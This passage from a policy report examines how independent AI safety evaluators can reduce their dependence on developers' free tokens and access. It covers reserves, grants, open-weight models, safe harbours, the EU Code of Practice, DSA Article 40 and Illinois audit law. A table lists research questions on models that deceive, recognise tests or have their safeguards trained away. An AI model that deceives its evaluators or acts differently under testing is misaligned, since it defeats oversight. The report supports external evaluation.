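| None | 5 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Three days | 4.9 | $98,000 | $294,000 |
| Three months | 2 | $40,000 | $120,000 |

Three days' notice, as Codex users had, reduces the reserve by only $2,000, while three months' notice reduces it by $60,000. The group can use these figures to estimate how much a longer notice period is worth when it negotiates with a developer.

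The group can also use the notice period to do essential work early. With three months' notice, it could redirect to essential work the $40,000 a month it normally spends on less important work. That $120,000 would pay for six months of essential use, more than enough to cover the two-month gap. With three days' notice, it could redirect only about $4,000 at its usual rate. However, some work can't be done early, such as testing a model that does not exist yet or writing software, for which staff need tokens each week.

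Five months is a reasonable first guess for the time needed to find new support, but it may be too short. The UK Alignment Project took more than five months from its deadline to its first awards, and a group might also have to wait for a round to open. If support ended without notice and the search took eight months, the group would need $160,000.

The group also has to be strict about what counts as essential. Tests for a report it has promised to a government probably qualify, as does the last part of a study that would be worthless unfinished. Extra attempts that only make an estimate slightly more precise usually do not. The group should review the figure at least twice a year, because its use and the developers' prices will change.

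A group that gets tokens from several developers might need a smaller reserve. If two developers each covered half its essential use and only one withdrew, $50,000 would last five months. But it would be risky to assume that both could never withdraw at once.

The reserve should be cash in the group's own bank account, because credits bought in advance from the same developer could expire, or become unusable if the developer blocked the account. A small nonprofit that can't set aside $100,000 could ask a funder for a written promise to provide it within two weeks of a cut-off. The nonprofit would then need only about $10,000 in cash to cover those two weeks.

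A reserve for tokens does not help a group that loses access to an unreleased model. The group's main cost is then the salaries of people who have nothing to test. If three evaluators each cost $25,000 a month, a 39-day pause like Anthropic's would cost about $97,500 in staff time, almost as much as the whole token reserve. The group can avoid much of that waste by keeping a project ready that they can start the same day, such as analysing saved transcripts or testing a released model.

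## Reducing reliance on developers' goodwill

A cash reserve keeps a group running through a gap in a developer's support, but the group is just as dependent once the support resumes. To become less dependent, it has to change who pays for its tokens, how freely the developer can cut it off, or whether it can do its work without that developer's models. A group can't buy access to unreleased models, so it needs either the developer's consent or a law that requires the developer to provide access.

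| Substitute | Money | Developer's discretion | Lack of alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants that pay list price | Replaces the gift | Leaves the developer free to refuse a customer | No change |
| Public or pooled computing | Replaces cloud credits | Ends it for work on open-weight models | Helps with general research |
| Open-weight models | Replaces token bills with computing costs | Ends it for copies already downloaded | Helps with general research, not with a developer's own systems |
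| Safe harbour | No change | Limits bans and lawsuits | No change |
| Legal right of access | Free under the EU's code | Limits it, if a regulator enforces the right | No change, but the developer can less easily exploit it |

### Grants that pay list price

Funders can pay for computing, as Coefficient Giving did with its $600,000 compute grant to Epoch AI. A group that pays for its tokens is an ordinary customer with no free allowance to lose, and its accounts show the full cost of its work.

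Philanthropists could afford to replace free tokens for the whole field. If 20 safety groups each needed $600,000 a year for this, like the imaginary group in the earlier example, they would need $12 million a year in total, about a sixth of what METR raised in six months.

The drawback is that charitable money would go to companies that now provide the tokens free. For $600,000, a funder could instead employ two evaluators for a year at the salary costs used earlier. Buying tokens is probably the better use of the money when a group publishes verdicts on the developer that supplies them. It makes less sense for a group that mainly uses a model to write software and could switch to a rival's model.

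A group that buys access with a grant must still follow the developer's usage policy, and the developer can still close its account. The group also depends more on its funder, which may already pay its salaries. This is usually safer than depending on the developer, since the group doesn't evaluate its funder, but some funders have investments in developers.

A funder should let the grantee move money budgeted for tokens from one developer to another, so that the grant is still useful if one of them blocks the grantee's account. The funder should also review the amount as prices change.

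### Public and pooled computing

Public computing is a better substitute for cloud credits than for model access. The UK's AI Research Resource gives researchers time on publicly funded supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. AI developers can't withdraw access to these machines, but the machines can't run Claude or GPT-6 Astra because Anthropic and OpenAI don't release those models' weights.

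The American NAIRR pilot is open to researchers at nonprofits as well as universities. Companies contribute resources, but the programme's reviewers decide who receives them. A company therefore can't cut off a group that criticises it as easily as it could end a private arrangement, though it could still stop contributing altogether.

Pooling money has a similar effect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, started its AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million from developers and philanthropists. A grantee that criticises one company still has funding from the others. But a pool gives little protection to research that all the companies dislike, such as a study arguing that none of them should release its next model. The fund is also small, because $10 million would replace a year of free tokens for only 16 groups like the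 one in the example.

### What an open-weight model can answer

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. That delay hardly matters for many research questions. But some questions are about one company's system, and no other model could be used to answer them, however short the delay.

| Research question | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|
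| Does a new test reliably detect deception? | Yes. Researchers can train a model to deceive and see whether the test catches it |
| What happens inside a model when it recognises a test? | Yes. Researchers can inspect its internal calculations, which a normal API hides |
| How easily can an attacker train away a model's safeguards? | Yes for that model, but the result may not apply to closed ones |
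| What can the most capable models do now? | No. The answer would be months out of date |
| How does Claude behave under pressure? | No, but the public version of Claude is enough |
| Did training reward an unreleased OpenAI model for deception? | No. Only OpenAI has the model and its training records |
| Does a developer monitor all its internal agents? | No. The question is about the company's procedures |

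Only the last two questions require a developer to open its internal systems. A group that sorts its projects this way may find that it can do most of its research without special access. An evaluator whose purpose is to warn the public before a release may find that it needs special access for most of its work.

The four-month gap also shows why early access is valuable. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in May, anyone might be able to download a model with the same ability in September. Finding the ability in May gives governments and companies time to prepare, but an evaluator that tests only open-weight models would not find it until criminals could already use it. Four months is an average, so a particular ability could take more or less time to spread. Developers also use some models internally before releasing them, and the gap between those models and open-weight ones is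 presumably longer.

Open-weight models aren't free to run. A group that rented eight chips at $3 an hour each and kept them running would pay about $17,500 a month. That could be cheap for a group that uses the chips constantly, but one that runs a few tests a week might do better to pay a hosting company by the token.

Future open-weight models also depend on developers' goodwill, because a developer can keep its next model closed. If the leading open-weight developers did so, open-weight models would fall further behind closed ones and become a less useful substitute.

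### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

Being able to pay for tokens doesn't protect researchers whose tests break a developer's rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research in the public interest, as long as the researchers followed established practices for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to close their accounts for that research.

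The difficulty is deciding who acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic left this decision to their own "sole discretion". Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbour was that companies should not have that power. Otherwise a company could read a damaging report and then decide that the researcher had acted in bad faith. A university or another neutral body could vouch for researchers before they start, or an outside panel could hear appeals from those who lose their accounts.

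Anthropic's exemptions and bug bounty, and OpenAI's appeals process, now offer parts of this protection, but they still leave the decision to the company. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice make a broader promise, agreeing not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results.

### Free access under the EU's Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety and security chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote, describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Measure 3.5 of that chapter covers the period after a model goes on sale. Developers that sign commit to giving an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to:

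- the most capable version on the market;
- its chain of thought, if there is one;
- the version with the fewest safeguards, and its chain of thought if available.

A developer can provide this access through an API, on its own hardware, at another site or by publishing the model's weights. It must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators, and it can't train its models on their tests without permission.

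It also promises not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for their tests or findings. In return, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which can't delay publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing would materially increase the danger.

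These terms are much better than those of an ordinary research credit programme. A small evaluator could get free tokens, hidden reasoning and a model with fewer safeguards without having to know an employee. The promise not to retaliate would also make publishing criticism less risky.

However, the developer sets the selection criteria, and the measure doesn't define an adequate number of evaluators. The developer also doesn't have to provide this access for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one it has shown to be safe. If a developer stopped inviting a critical evaluator to test unreleased models, it could argue that this was neither legal nor technical retaliation.

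Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires signatories to have qualified outside evaluators assess models that pose systemic risks before release, with a similar exception for models that are no more dangerous than a safe one. Signatories must give the evaluators enough access, information, time and computing power. The Code says at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations, which is about how long METR had for its *Frontier Risk Report*. But the developer appoints the evaluators, and if it can't find qualified ones after an early search, it can proceed without them. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

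The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, can check some of this. A developer must send it a report on each model that describes the access and resources external evaluators received. The evaluators can also give the AI Office this information directly, which would make it harder for a developer to present a week of restricted testing as a thorough review.

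### Who has signed the Code, and who has used it

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, lists Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code. Anthropic has also signed, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta refused to sign, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also counts Chinese AI companies among the notable absentees. Evaluators can often download the weights of these absentees' models, but they can't use the Code to ask for anything else.

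There seems to be no public record of an evaluator obtaining access under Measure 3.5, though some may have done so under confidential agreements or without mentioning the rule. Outside groups do test signatories' models, but developers arranged such tests before the Code existed, so these tests aren't evidence that the Code has changed anything. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it follows the Code, lists outside evaluations among the additional evidence the company considers when deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

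Until recently, developers risked little by ignoring the measure, because the AI Office's enforcement powers only began on 2 August 2026. In May, the Commission did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos model, although OpenAI had given the Commission access to one of its own new models. IAPP reports that a Commission spokesperson told reporters the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once it had those powers. A nonprofit was unlikely to get access more easily than the regulator.

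The AI Office is also still working out which evaluators qualify. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a July workshop on how independent and skilled external evaluators should be. Groups that receive free tokens should follow the results closely. The AI Office is unlikely to treat free access as a conflict of interest, because the Code requires it, but it might object to tokens that a group uses for its own engineering.

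A group can test Measure 3.5 now by asking a signatory for its published selection criteria, applying in writing for access to a particular model under the measure, and keeping the reply. If the developer has no criteria or refuses without giving a reason, the group can tell the AI Office, which would then have a specific case to examine.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives researchers a stronger right. Under Article 40, very large platforms must let qualifying researchers use data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts. Researchers who want non-public data apply to a national regulator, which vets them and sends the request to the platform. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data or if releasing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.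 But the regulator decides, which is the main difference from the AI Code.

The EU has begun to enforce Article 40. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). On 5 December it fined X €120 million for breaking three of the DSA's transparency rules, including the one on researchers' access. This was the first non-compliance decision under the DSA (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026).

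Enforcement has been slow. The European Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and accepted the company's plan to comply on 16 July 2026 (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X then had six months to carry out the plan, so researchers might wait more than three years from the start of the case for access they already had a legal right to. AI models change so quickly that an evaluator with the same right would, after a similar delay, have lost its chance to study the model it had asked about.

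The plan might not fully solve the problem either. Tech Policy Press notes that the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, called it "overall inadequate", and that the Commission accepted it only after clarifying how X must carry it out. X also has to undergo an independent audit.

Researchers who get access may still receive incomplete data. The article in Tech Policy Press also describes an audit that compared the data from Meta's and TikTok's research tools with what users actually see. It concludes that getting access is only part of the problem. An AI evaluator could face a similar problem if the version of a model it received for testing behaved differently from the one customers use. To check, the evaluator should run a few of the same tests through an ordinary paid account and compare the results.

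A right like this can also become a political target. On 28 January 2026, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's reasons for fining X and presented them as a secret censorship decision (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). An EU order to open an American AI model to outside critics might well provoke the same response.

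### Audits in Illinois and the White House Accord

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when it enacted SB 315. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York have similar AI safety laws, but DLA Piper (2026) identifies the audit requirement as the main way Illinois's differs.

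Every year, a large developer must hire a third party to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. The framework has to cover the risks of the developer's internal use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so an auditor may have to look at systems that outsiders can't normally see. According to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The summary also lists a requirement to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

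The law makes it harder for a developer to avoid outside scrutiny, but it gives no particular nonprofit a right to do the work. The developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. The developer also writes the framework, so a company that makes vague promises may pass more easily than one that makes strict ones. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test it promised without asking whether they were the right tests.

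The fines are also small for companies of this size. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so embarrassment may deter developers more than the fines do.

It is unclear whether METR could be an auditor under this law, because a lawyer might argue that free tokens give it a financial interest. A group that hopes to do these audits from 2028 should get legal advice on its in-kind support well before then.

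The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also provides for outside checks but is not legally binding. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

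Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord has no common auditor or standard testing method. A company could satisfy it with a friendly consultancy and a short confidential report. But the signatories include Meta, which rejected the EU's Code, and they plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. The Accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal, also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Nonprofits could use that sentence to argue for a federal rule.

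| Rule | Who chooses the outsider | What the outsider can see | What happens if a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 3.5 | Developer, using published criteria | Released models, their reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards | The AI Office can act under the AI Act, but companies need not sign the Code |
| DSA, Article 40 | Regulator, for non-public data | Data from very large online platforms | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
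| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Whatever the auditor needs to check the safety framework | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord | Developer | Not specified | No legal penalty |

### Cost

Tokens are a small part of the burden of a rule that forces developers to support evaluators. Even the $12 million worth of tokens that 20 groups might use in a year would be about 0.1% of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter.

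Staff time is a more serious objection. Engineers have to set up accounts, answer questions and check reports for confidential information, often in the busy weeks before a release. A small developer could find this hard, which is why Illinois exempts companies below its revenue threshold from audits and the EU's Code offers small companies help from the AI Office. Companies the size of OpenAI and Anthropic can hire people to do this work.

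Evaluators also have to pay staff, so governments or philanthropists would have to fund salaries if they wanted smaller groups to benefit from an access rule.

### Security

Each additional evaluator increases the risk of a leak. If each had a 2% chance a year of exposing a model without safeguards, the yearly chance of at least one exposure would be about 6% with three evaluators and 18% with ten. The theft of METR's API key and the faulty test environment behind Anthropic's July incidents show that the danger is real.

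The Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate" and says they should be secure and suited to their purpose. When the EU was drafting its Code, some industry commenters asked it to accept outside research and bug bounties in place of mandatory access. These alternatives are safer, but an outsider looking for bugs in a public product can't find out what a developer's internal models do.

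A better reply is to restrict only the most dangerous access. Under Measure 3.5, a developer can give fewer evaluators access to the version without safeguards than to the public one, impose stricter security on them and have them work on the developer's hardware. The METR theft supports this approach. The stolen key worked only on publicly available models, so the thieves used the developer's computing time but got nothing they couldn't have bought.

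### The quality of evaluators

Developers can also object that a poor evaluation may be worse than none. An inexperienced group might miss a dangerous ability because it used the model badly, and its report would then falsely reassure people. It might also mistake a software error for a sign of danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that there may be too few qualified assessors to meet the Code's requirements.

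Governments and companies have started to set standards for AI evaluation. Under the EU's Code, people may be considered qualified if they have a doctorate, published research or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, have designed a widely used evaluation, or have worked in the field for three years. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the UK and the EU, has issued a best-practice document that describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trust in AI. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the company's advice on designing valid tests.

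If a developer decides which groups are qualified to evaluate its models, it can reject a demanding evaluator and give lack of experience as the reason. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a regulator decides which researchers qualify for access to platforms' non-public data. An AI regulator could similarly publish a list of approved evaluators and assign one to each developer. Assigning evaluators would also stop developers from choosing lenient ones. The regulator would need staff who understand the tests, but many people with that knowledge already work for the developers or for groups that rely on them.
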